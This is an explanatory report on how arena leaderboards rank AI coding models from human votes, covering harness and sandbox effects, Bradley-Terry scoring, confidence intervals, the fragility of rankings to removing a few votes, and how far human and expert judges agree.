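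Arena (2026) added another leaderboard to Code Arena on November 24, for 3D applications.

### Swapping the harness

In September 2026, researchers at Arena and the University of California, Berkeley studied the harness more directly by running seven models in each of three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *HarnessTax*). They used 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. Each of the 21 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt. The researchers applied the same fixed price list to all the harnesses. Success rates hardly changed with the harness, but the cost of similar results differed by as much as a factor of five.

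Thirty tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects, since a single task is worth 3.3 percentage points, but other researchers have found much the same. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran each harness unchanged to measure chance variation, and found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that models did no better on average in their own developer's harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses and found small differences in success but very large differences in token use.

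| Study | Models and harnesses | Difference in success | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarnessTax* | 7 models, 3 harnesses | Nearly none | Up to 5 times |
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 harnesses | At most 2–5 points where the data could set a limit; 8–14 in some pairings | From under 10% to 3–4 times |
| Arjmandi | 2 models, each in its developer's harness and a neutral one | 1.25 points, in opposite directions | Estimated at 1.2–1.6 times per solved task |
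| Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 0–8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |

Some large effects don't show up in the averages. In Liu and Han's experiments, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Arjmandi found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from code repositories, but almost 24 points higher on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so both differences need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

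*How good is your harness?* separates the contributions of models and harnesses to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. This is hard to reconcile with *HarnessTax*, which used tasks from the same benchmark. The choice of harnesses may be part of the explanation, since the three mature products in *HarnessTax* are likely to differ less than the best and worst harnesses submitted to a public benchmark. Both results are compatible with the finding that particular models do much better in particular harnesses.

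The sandbox can also affect success rates. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on computing resources, and the model succeeded more often when the limits were looser. With a strict limit, a brief jump in memory use can shut down a program that would otherwise have finished. Time limits have similar effects. In Arjmandi's experiments, 22 of the 81 runs that reached the time limit had already produced a correct patch.

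All of these studies measured success with automatic checks, which ignore appearance, so they may underestimate how much a harness affects votes. Voters notice the colors, the spacing and the gray boxes, and a system prompt can change all of these without affecting whether the application works. The JSON experiment found large effects on votes, but it used older models and an unusually restrictive format. The paired GPT-5.6 Sol entries on Code Arena are a better test for current models.

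Arena (2026) draws attention to cost in its summary of *HarnessTax*. Voters comparing two chess games cannot see that one cost five times as much to build, and they would probably choose the better game even if they could. Someone who has to pay for thousands of applications might not choose the better one at that price.

### BigCodeArena

BigCodeArena, which opened in February 2025, can run code in ten languages and eight environments, including React and PyGame, a Python game library. Zhuo and colleagues advertised it in open-source communities and offered users free access to the models instead of payment. They also recruited 15 volunteer experts, who had to vary their requests and continue each conversation for at least two turns.

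Voters see the code of both answers next to the running results. They can play a game or click through a website, as on WebDev Arena, and they can edit the code and run it again. A voter who finds a missing import, for example, can add it and see whether the rest of the game is any good. This makes the vote better informed, but leaves it unclear whether the vote applies to the model's original game or the repaired one. Voters can also judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability and a few other qualities separately, which gives some idea of why they voted as they did.

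The site shows the results only after both models have finished and both programs have run. This prevents people from voting for a model because it was faster, which they can do with Code Arena's live display. But it also hides speed differences, which matter to real users.

BigCodeArena also controls how often each model appears. Every model i has a weight wᵢ, and the probability that the site chooses models i and j for a comparison is

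p(i, j) = wᵢwⱼ / (the sum of the same product over all possible pairs)

Suppose there are ten established models with weight 1 and one new model with weight 2. The 45 pairs of established models each contribute 1 to the sum and the ten pairs with the new model each contribute 2, for a total of 65. The new model then appears in 20/65, or 31%, of the comparisons, up from 18% with equal weights. The extra comparisons give a new model a usable score sooner.

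In five months, Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. For the ranking, they removed conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code had run, which left 4,731 votes, or about a third. This excludes the vote of someone who asked for a chess game, compared the two results and voted straight away. The filter was more likely to keep votes from the 15 experts, who had to continue for a second turn. It probably removes many careless votes, but it also makes the sample less like ordinary use.

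The models also chose different languages and environments for the same request, which could have made the comparison unfair. Zhuo and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking twice, once using only votes where both answers used the same environment and once using only votes where both used the same language. The order stayed broadly the same, with o3-mini and o1-mini at the top and Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind.

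WebDev Arena had ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet second, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ahead of o3-mini. The two sites used different harnesses, attracted different people and collected different requests, and BigCodeArena's requests included scientific computing and algorithm problems. Any of these differences could explain why BigCodeArena reversed the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Voters on both sites ran the code before voting, so running it was not enough to make the rankings agree.

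### Copilot Arena and Design Arena

Copilot Arena (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes inside a code editor from programmers working on their own projects. As they type, the tool suggests two ways to continue the code, each from a different model, and accepting one counts as a vote. The programmers see a short piece of code rather than a finished application, and they choose before running it.

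The programmers in this setting know what the code is for and will have to use whatever they accept, so they have more reason to choose carefully than visitors to a public website. But they can easily miss a fault that appears only when the program runs.

Copilot Arena's rankings differed from those of static benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of tasks. Chi, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the more realistic mix of code and tasks in people's own projects. That is plausible, but the difference alone does not show which ranking is more accurate, and programmers may prefer code that looks familiar or is quick to read. The result has limited bearing on requests for whole applications, because a model can be good at finishing a line of someone else's code but bad at designing a chess game, or vice versa.

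Visitors to Design Arena also vote on pairs of outputs, but the site covers more than code. By August 2026, it included websites, full-stack applications, games, slides, logos and video, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies. Voters can play a game for several minutes but can only look at a logo.

Design Arena has separate leaderboards for models, for application builders such as Replit, and for coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code. The builder and agent leaderboards rank whole products, including the harness. This helps someone choosing a product to buy, but if Devin beats Claude Code, readers can't tell from the ranking whether the model or the harness made the difference.

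Design Arena treats a score as reliable after about 200 comparisons. If a model wins half of 200 votes, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is about 7 percentage points. So 200 votes are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to separate two models that would win 50% and 55% of their votes.

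## Turning votes into scores and ranks

By June 19, 2026, Code Arena had 391,241 votes on 90 models, according to Arena's leaderboard. Ninety models can form 4,005 pairs, so each pair would have about 98 votes on average, too few to rank the models by their head-to-head results. Arena instead uses all the votes to estimate one score per model, with a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

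### From odds to arena scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ. The probability that i beats j in a vote is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with twice its opponent's strength wins two votes out of three, which is odds of 2 to 1. These odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if no voter has compared A with C.

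Leaderboards publish logarithms of the strengths, so that people can subtract scores instead of dividing strengths. A model's arena score is sᵢ = 400 × log₁₀ πᵢ plus a constant. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction above by πᵢ then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

A lead of 120 points means odds of 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1. Code Arena's top model led by 77 points in September 2026, which corresponds to odds of 1.56 to 1, or about 61% of votes if there are no ties. On the June leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 points and GLM-5.2 had 1,593, a gap that corresponds to 59% of votes.

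These percentages depend on the base of the logarithm. Arena says it converts scores by multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, but does not mention a base. With natural logarithms, a 77-point lead would mean winning only 55% of votes. The published margins of error show that the scale uses base 10. In December 2025, the top model on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had 4,088 votes and a margin of 12 points either way. A rough calculation for that many votes gives a margin of about 11 points in base 10 and about 25 with natural logarithms.

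### Fitting the scores

The strengths are unknown, so Arena looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With two models this is simple. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the probability of that sequence of votes is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, where p is A's chance of winning each one. This is highest at p = 0.6, which puts A ahead by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or 70 points. With many models, the fit maximizes the sum, over all votes, of

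log P(winner beats loser)

This is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes.

With three or more models, the fitted scores usually can't match every pair's results exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. The first two results imply that A should win 69% of votes against C, but it won only 60%. The best fit puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C, which predicts that A wins 57% of votes against B and 63% against C. Both percentages differ from the actual votes, but together they give A 57 + 63 = 120 wins, the same as its actual total. At the best fit, every model's predicted total wins equal its actual total.

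Adding 50 points to every score would change none of the predictions, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score to set the scale. Chatbot Arena sets Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*.

The scores also have to be corrected for how the site chooses pairs. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe showing closely matched models together more often, because those comparisons need more votes. They then weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of appearing. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the scores would settle at the same values without these weights. It is only approximately right, so unweighted scores would partly depend on which opponents the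 site chose for each model.

### Ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model. Voters who often choose "tie" therefore bring the models' scores closer together. For example, if A has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties against B, counting ties as half a win gives A a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties would give A a lead of 120 points.

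Ties also affect how to interpret a lead in score. A 77-point lead corresponds to a 61% share of votes when ties count as half a win. If 26% of votes are ties, as on WebDev Arena, a model with that lead wins 48% of all votes and loses 26%, so it wins about 65% of the votes that aren't ties.

Other versions of the model give ties a probability of their own. Scorio, a software library for rankings, includes two of them. In the Davidson model from 1970, the probability of a tie is

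ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.7, two equal models tie 26% of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, they tie 22% of the time. The strengths then describe the decisive votes directly, and ties no longer shrink the gaps.

### Confidence intervals

A different set of voters would have produced somewhat different scores. The bootstrap estimates how different by resampling the site's existing votes. If there are 10,000 votes, it draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then fits the scores again. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval.

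Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a formula known as the sandwich estimator and chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. The formula also remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation, but its intervals are then for the best-fitting scores, which may predict individual pairs badly. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the site's leaderboards, also calculates intervals from a formula. This and other changes made it more than 30 times as fast as the old code.

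Either way, the interval accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If the sandbox broke one model's games more often than another's, more votes would narrow the interval around the wrong score.

### Rank spread

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place when the scores are in order, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range of ranks that a model could hold, given every model's confidence interval:

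- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

The top of LMArena's table from December 2025 shows how this works:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1,520 | 1,508–1,532 | 4,088 | 1 |
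| 2 | OpenAI | 1,484 | 1,467–1,501 | 1,647 | 2–5 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1,480 | 1,468–1,492 | 4,010 | 2–5 |
| 4 | Google | 1,478 | 1,468–1,488 | 9,066 | 2–5 |
| 5 | Google | 1,465 | 1,452–1,478 | 2,233 | 2–5 |
| 6 | OpenAI | 1,398 | 1,386–1,410 | 3,949 | 6–12 |

The second-place model, from OpenAI, has an interval from 1,467 to 1,501. Only the leader's interval lies entirely above 1,501, so the OpenAI model's best rank is 2. Four other models have upper limits above 1,467, so its worst rank is 5. The leader was the only one of the 32 models with a single possible rank.

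A model with few votes has a wide spread of possible ranks. The model in 13th place had 7,489 votes and a spread of 12–15. The next model was one point behind, but had only 1,404 votes and a spread of 8–17. It could therefore have been much better than the 13th-place model, or somewhat worse.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but the votes can sometimes still separate them. For example, the models in 12th and 15th place had 1,381 ± 14 and 1,360 ± 9 points, and their spreads overlap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference is √(14² + 9²), or about 17 points. The difference is 21 points, so the evidence favors the higher-ranked model.

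Rank spreads can also be too narrow. The sample output of *Arena-Rank* gives a standard 95% interval for each model separately. Among 32 such intervals, we would expect one or two to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues had instead used a joint interval for all the models, designed so that, with high probability, no model would rank lower than it should.

### How many votes a comparison needs

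Suppose model A would win 55% of decisive votes against B, a lead of 35 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equal models, the number of votes needed is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.55, the answer is about 780. The number grows quickly as the models get closer:

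| True win rate | Lead in points | Decisive votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

If 26% of votes are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 1,060 votes in total. If A and B are compared only through other opponents, each would need about 1,560 decisive votes even if the opponents' scores were known exactly, because the difference between A's and B's scores contains the errors of both. But these votes also help to rate the opponents.

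Scoring with a test suite requires no voters. On SWE-bench Verified, both models attempt the same 500 tasks. Suppose A alone solves 50 of them, B alone solves 25, and they get the same result on the other 425. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The evaluators can run both models more times to average out the variation between attempts. But more runs do not correct faulty tests, and they provide little evidence about whether A would also lead on 500 other tasks.

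### When one number is not enough

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model a single strength for all requests. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes against model B on games but only 40% on websites. If half the requests are for games, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 rating points. If the share of games falls to a quarter, A wins 47.5% and trails by 17 points, although neither model has changed. Code Arena's share of games is shrinking. Separate leaderboards for each category reduce this problem, but each has fewer votes.

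A single strength also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A group of voters can produce a cycle even when each voter is perfectly consistent. Imagine three chess games and three equal groups of voters, each of which cares about only one quality:

| Voters care about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A | B | C |
| Usability | B | C | A |
| Appearance | C | A | B |

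A beats B with two of the three groups, B beats C with two, and C beats A with two. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fit gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, though the true split is two to one. More votes reduce the uncertainty in these equal scores but don't fix the predictions. If the site shows A against B more often than the other pairs and does not correct for this, A scores higher than B because of the uneven pairing.

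Chiang and colleagues' table of win rates contains an apparent cycle among chat models. Claude 2.1 won 58% of its comparisons with Gemini Pro, Gemini Pro won 54% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1. But the first figure comes from only 74 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the cycle may well be due to chance.

### Repeat voters and a changing mix

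Confidence intervals usually treat votes as independent. If 1,000 people each vote once on two equally good models, the margin of error on the win rate is about 3 percentage points. If 100 people each vote ten times, and each person always picks the same model, there are only 100 independent opinions and the margin is about 10 points. Most repeat voters are presumably less consistent than that, but an interval that ignores repeat voting is still too narrow. Chatbot Arena's first 243,329 votes came from 90,051 people, an average of 2.7 votes each. A bootstrap that resamples people, keeping each person's votes together, would account for this, but it would not correct for people who vote strategically to promote a model.

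The fit also pools votes from different months as if voters kept making the same kinds of requests. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, where a visitor normally talks to one model, into comparisons between two random models, and in May it started counting these votes. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena discards comparisons where the visitor skips the vote, so the new data contain no ties. Since ties pull scores together, this alone could widen the gaps between models. Arena expected the extra votes to narrow the confidence intervals, but a narrower interval does not show that the score still measures the same thing. Arena also added terms to the fit on several leaderboards, though not Code Arena's, to correct for two biases in the new votes.

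A model's opponents also change, and Arena added at least nine models to the Code Arena leaderboard in the first 23 days of October 2026. The fit accounts for the quality of opponents, but new ones can still shift a model's score if win rates depend on more than a single strength per model. For example, if a model does especially well against plain-looking applications, its score can fall when rivals with better designs arrive.

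One alternative is to update the scores after each vote, as the Elo system in chess does, so that recent votes count most. Arena explains that such scores never settle but do adapt to a changing mix, unlike a fit to all the votes, which can settle. Chatbot Arena originally published Elo scores and switched to Bradley-Terry for more precise estimates.

### The same lead at different success rates

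An arena score doesn't measure how many applications work. Suppose model A builds a working chess game 90% of the time and model B 80% of the time, independently. Voters choose the working game when only one works, and otherwise split evenly. Only A's game works in 18% of comparisons and only B's in 8%, so voters split evenly on the remaining 74%. A therefore wins 18 + 37 = 55% of votes, which puts its arena score 35 points above B's.

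Now suppose that A succeeds 20% of the time and B 10%. Only A's game works in 18% of comparisons, only B's works in 8%, and A again leads by 35 points. On a test suite, the first pair would score 90% and 80%, and this one 20% and 10%. Nobody could distinguish the pairs from the votes unless another model had been compared with both. Even then, the leaderboard would show only which pair is better, not how often the models in either pair fail. If every model on the site improved but voters' preferences stayed the same, the gaps between scores would not change.

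### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model comes first. Even for just two votes, Chatbot Arena's dataset of 57,477 offers about 1.65 billion combinations, far too many to try one by one. They instead adapted a shortcut from statistics called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose a pair of models, such as the top two.
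2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap the most.
4. Remove those votes and fit the scores again to see whether the order really changes.

To test the whole top five, the method compares models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pair. Every change it reports is real because of the final fit. It can still miss changes, since several votes may matter little individually but a great deal together. Processing about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

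Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the leader on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to make Python code that others could install, and the other asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred GPT-4's both times. That makes the votes unusual but not necessarily wrong, since the users may have wanted something simpler.

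The method gave very different results on other datasets. The last column in the table gives the number of votes that changed the group of models sharing first place, using intervals instead of exact scores. A model shares first place if no other model's interval is entirely above its own.

| Data | Judges | Total votes | Removed to change the leader | Share | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
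| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.171% | 160 |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.253% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

WebDev Arena is the most relevant of these to coding benchmarks. Removing 18 votes was enough to swap its top two models. When ranks accounted for confidence intervals, the leader was alone in first place, and changing that required removing 160 votes (1.52%). The data are from a small, early release, so they do not show how fragile Code Arena's current ranking is.

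MT-bench was the most robust. It consists of 80 prepared conversations on subjects such as mathematics and writing, and 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, supplied the human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the result is due to the experts and the careful questions. They may be right, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because MT-bench has only six models and so a larger share of its votes involve the top two. On average, each MT-bench model takes part in about a third of the votes, compared with less than 5% for a model on Chatbot Arena, which has at least 45 models.

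### Why close scores flip

Between two models, removing 11 of the leader's wins reverses a lead of 505 votes to 495, while reversing a lead of 550 to 450 takes 101 removals. When many models are ranked together, removing upsets shifts the scores most. At the best fit, a model's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Removing its loss to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time lowers its predicted wins by 0.9 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its score must rise to make the two equal again. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises the score less, because predicted wins fall by only 0.5.

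The effect is still tiny, since removing two such upsets raises the score of a model with 4,000 votes by about 0.4 points. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore probably almost level, and their order meant little even before any votes were removed. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes, and when they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required 63. Close competition at the top also makes sports rankings easy to change. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, or 0.016%, was enough to change the top team.

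Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. WebDev Arena's leader never changed, although each trial removed about 105 votes and the method needed to remove only 18 to change it. The leader changed only in Chatbot Arena's human-vote data, and only in 23 of the 100 trials. Ordinary sampling error can favor either model, whereas the method chooses votes whose removal shifts the ranking in one direction.

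More votes reduce sampling error but do little to reduce this kind of fragility. If A leads B by 505 votes to 495, the lead could easily be due to chance, and removing 1.1% of the votes reverses it. If A leads by 50,500 to 49,500, chance is an unlikely explanation, but removing 1.0% of the votes still reverses the lead. In the second case, A is very probably better by the voters' standards, but only by 3 or 4 points, so someone choosing between the two could reasonably decide on price.

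## How far human judges agree

WebDev Arena collects only one vote per pair of applications, so its data cannot be used to measure how often two people would agree. While building *WebDevJudge*, a benchmark for testing model judges, Li and colleagues had experts judge some of those pairs again. The experts agreed with the original voter in about half of the cases, or about three-quarters when ties are excluded.

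### From 10,501 votes to 1,713

Li and colleagues began with a public release of 10,501 votes and kept about a sixth of them:

| Step | Cases removed | Cases left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove repeated requests | 3,771 | 6,730 |
| Remove requests that are unsafe, unclear or call for little interaction | 4,270 | 2,460 |
| Remove cases where a screenshot shows a failure, such as a blank page | 646 | 1,814 |
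| Remove cases where the server reports an error | 101 | 1,713 |

The second step removed the most requests. A language model scored each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it called for, and only those scoring 8 or more were kept. In the examples given to the model as a guide, a game of chess gets 9, a site for selling craft chocolate gets 5, and a request for a unique and incredibly beautiful design gets 3. A request for a bakery's website would probably have been dropped too. For most of the remaining requests, judges can base their verdict on how well the result works, which should make it easier for them to agree.

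Removing broken applications has the opposite effect, because it eliminates easy choices between a working game and a blank page. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the agreement rates below may be higher or lower than those for WebDev Arena as a whole.

### Two experts and the original voter

Two of the *WebDevJudge* researchers, both with a background in software engineering, judged 100 cases again after trying the running applications. They later judged 50 cases using a rubric.

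| Who is compared | Ties count | Ties left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert and original voter | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Two experts, rubric written by people | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Experts, rubric written by a model | 90.0% | 95.1% |
| Two people choosing at random | 33.3% | 50.0% |

It is easier to agree by luck when there are only two options, but that explains only part of the jump between the columns, from 65% to 91.3%. The experts gave the same verdict in 65 of the 100 cases. Even if all 65 were agreements about a winner, a rate of 91.3% means they chose opposite winners in at most 6 cases. In the other 29 or more disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other didn't. So when both experts thought one application was better, they nearly always agreed on which, and most of their disagreements were about how big a difference has to be to count.

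The experts and the original voters chose opposite winners more often, in up to 15 of the 100 cases. Some voters were probably careless, but the disagreement has other possible causes. The voter wrote the request and knew what it was for, while the experts had to guess. The experts also saw the applications in a new environment, where something that failed on the day of the vote may have worked, or the other way round. And the two experts were colleagues with similar training, which would make them agree with each other more than with a stranger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the shared biases of one professional group.

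### The rubric tree

To raise agreement, Li and colleagues gave the experts a tree-shaped rubric for each request. Its main branches are their three criteria: intention, static quality (what is on the page) and dynamic behavior (what happens when someone uses it). Each branch divides into smaller parts, down to items a judge can answer yes or no. For a chess game, the static branch might end in "shows whose turn it is" and the dynamic branch in "a pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece". The share of items that pass gives a score for each branch and for the whole application.

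A person needs about 20 minutes to write a tree, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them. The trees average about 30 yes-or-no items, more than half of which are static. The model did well with requests that referred to real products, and sometimes went into more detail than the human writers. For general requests, some of its items were too specific or too broad.

The experts also followed written guidelines. They had to use the applications, put working features before looks unless the request was about design, and avoid a tie if they saw any important difference. They used the rubric to decide difficult cases.

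With the rubric and guidelines, agreement rose by 27 points when ties are counted but by only about 4 when they are excluded, and chance could easily produce a 4-point rise in samples this small. The experts had already agreed about winners. The new rules mainly seem to have helped them agree on when to call a tie, which a single sentence in the guidelines might have done without any rubric.

Li and colleagues then used the model-written rubrics to label the rest of a 700-case sample. They removed 46 cases that were harmful or broken, which left 654, including 109 ties. On a subset of these, the annotators agreed 89.7% of the time.

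### Does agreement mean quality?

High agreement shows that two judges applied the same standard, but not that the user shares it. In the earlier chess example, one game is drab but follows every rule, and the other is beautiful but lets a king castle out of check. Under the guidelines, both experts should choose the drab game, even if they and the user would prefer the beautiful one. The agreement rate would then be 100%, but the label would be wrong for that user.

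The rubric may still have helped by making the experts check features they would otherwise have skipped. Comparing the rubric-based verdicts with the original votes would help test this. Without a rubric, the experts matched the voters' choice of winner 77.4% of the time. That figure should rise if the rubric made them better at finding what the user wanted. If it stays the same while the experts agree more with each other, they are mostly applying the preferences of the rubric's author instead of the user's. *WebDevJudge* reports the comparison only for verdicts made without a rubric. Since some of the original votes were careless, a better test would have the users vote again after using both applications for a week.

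Another test is to have two people with different priorities write rubrics for the same request. If the winner changes with the rubric, then what the label calls "quality" depends on who wrote the rubric. The 90% agreement with model-written rubrics is mildly reassuring, but the model worked from a human-written example, and both versions used the same three branches.

Rubrics don't always produce agreement. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier projects in which designers disagreed a great deal despite following a general rubric. They suspect that rigid rating tasks are poorly suited to design, because designers often have to choose between two flawed screens with different strengths.

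### Inattention, testing and taste

Two people can disagree about the same pair of chess games because one wasn't paying attention, because they tried different things, or because they have different tastes. These causes affect a ranking in very different ways.

Inattention is the most familiar explanation for disagreement between judges. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, a researcher suggests that some of the influential votes on Chatbot Arena came from people who clicked the wrong button or weren't paying attention. Errors like these go in both directions and mostly average out.

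Collecting more votes may not correct for differences in how voters test the programs. Suppose voters compare two chess games, one beautiful and one drab, and the beautiful one mishandles castling out of check. 30% of voters try that move, discover the fault and vote for the drab game. The other 70% never try it and vote for the beautiful one. Two random voters then agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and the beautiful game wins 70 to 30. Everyone would have chosen the drab game if they had seen the fault, but more votes would not correct the result if most voters still missed it.

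Judges would still differ in taste even if they were all careful and saw the same things. Collecting more votes would then only give a more accurate estimate of how tastes are distributed among the voters.

In principle, a site could separate three causes of disagreement. Judges who contradict themselves when shown the same pair twice were probably inattentive. If two judges disagree after testing the games on their own but agree after watching the same recording of both, they had tested the games differently. Disagreement that remains after both checks comes mostly from taste or from different readings of the request.

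### Designers looking at the same screens

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) used still images, so judges could not differ in how they tested the designs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed mobile screens from 100 descriptions, and 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs, with no option to call a tie. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, which is the rate that would result if the designers split about 75 to 25 on every pair of screens. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.248.

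The designers agreed more about some kinds of screen than others. They agreed 72% of the time on forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time on login pages, camera screens and media players, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. Some liked light themes because they were legible and trustworthy, while others found dark ones more premium. Some wanted one obvious button, while others thought such a sparse screen lacked features. These sound like real differences of taste, though people can also invent good reasons for choices they made at random.

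Peng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that at least part of the disagreement comes from stable personal preferences. They trained models to predict each designer's choices, and a model trained on that designer's own ratings did better than one trained on all 20 designers' ratings, although it had a twentieth of the data. Random choices can't be predicted this way. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports exactly the same rates of agreement, apparently from the same ratings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

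*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studied posters, logos and other graphic designs from four image models. Two groups of five designers ranked the results on nine criteria, with 80 requests for each criterion. The published rank correlations imply that two designers put a pair of images in the same order about 61% of the time when judging whether the text was correct, but only 55% of the time when judging color harmony. People agree more on what they can check against the request.

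Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the designers formed factions. They looked for cycles in the majority's preferences, like the one among the three chess games described earlier. If all five designers ranked the images at random, cycles would appear for 21% of requests. They argue that factions with unrelated tastes should produce more cycles than this, and that a weak shared preference combined with individual differences should produce fewer. The observed rates were between 6% and 15%, so they conclude that there were no factions.

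That conclusion is too strong. If three designers like dark themes and two like light ones, the three decide every majority vote, and no cycle can appear. So the test can miss two opposing groups, the pattern one might expect from the reasons in *DesignPref*. The results do rule out purely random choices.

### Experts and crowds

If professional designers disagree this much, replacing the public with experts may not make an arena more reliable. Testing this would require both groups to judge the same applications. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected only the expert judgments. Its 194 judges, who had professional experience in design, web development, research or related work, cast 4,075 votes comparing websites and web applications from ten AI tools. They had to view each page in full, did not know which tool had made it, and could not call a tie.

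The experts answered the question "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?", which calls for a professional judgment. A designer might deliver a safe page to a client while personally preferring a stranger one. Visitors to Code Arena give their own preferences. If experts and visitors ranked the tools differently, the wording of the question could be part of the reason.

*UI-Bench* has no crowd ratings for comparison and reports no agreement rate. It should be possible to calculate the rate, because each pair of tools received about three votes on average for each request. Jung and colleagues say, citing research from 2003, that expert taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately well.

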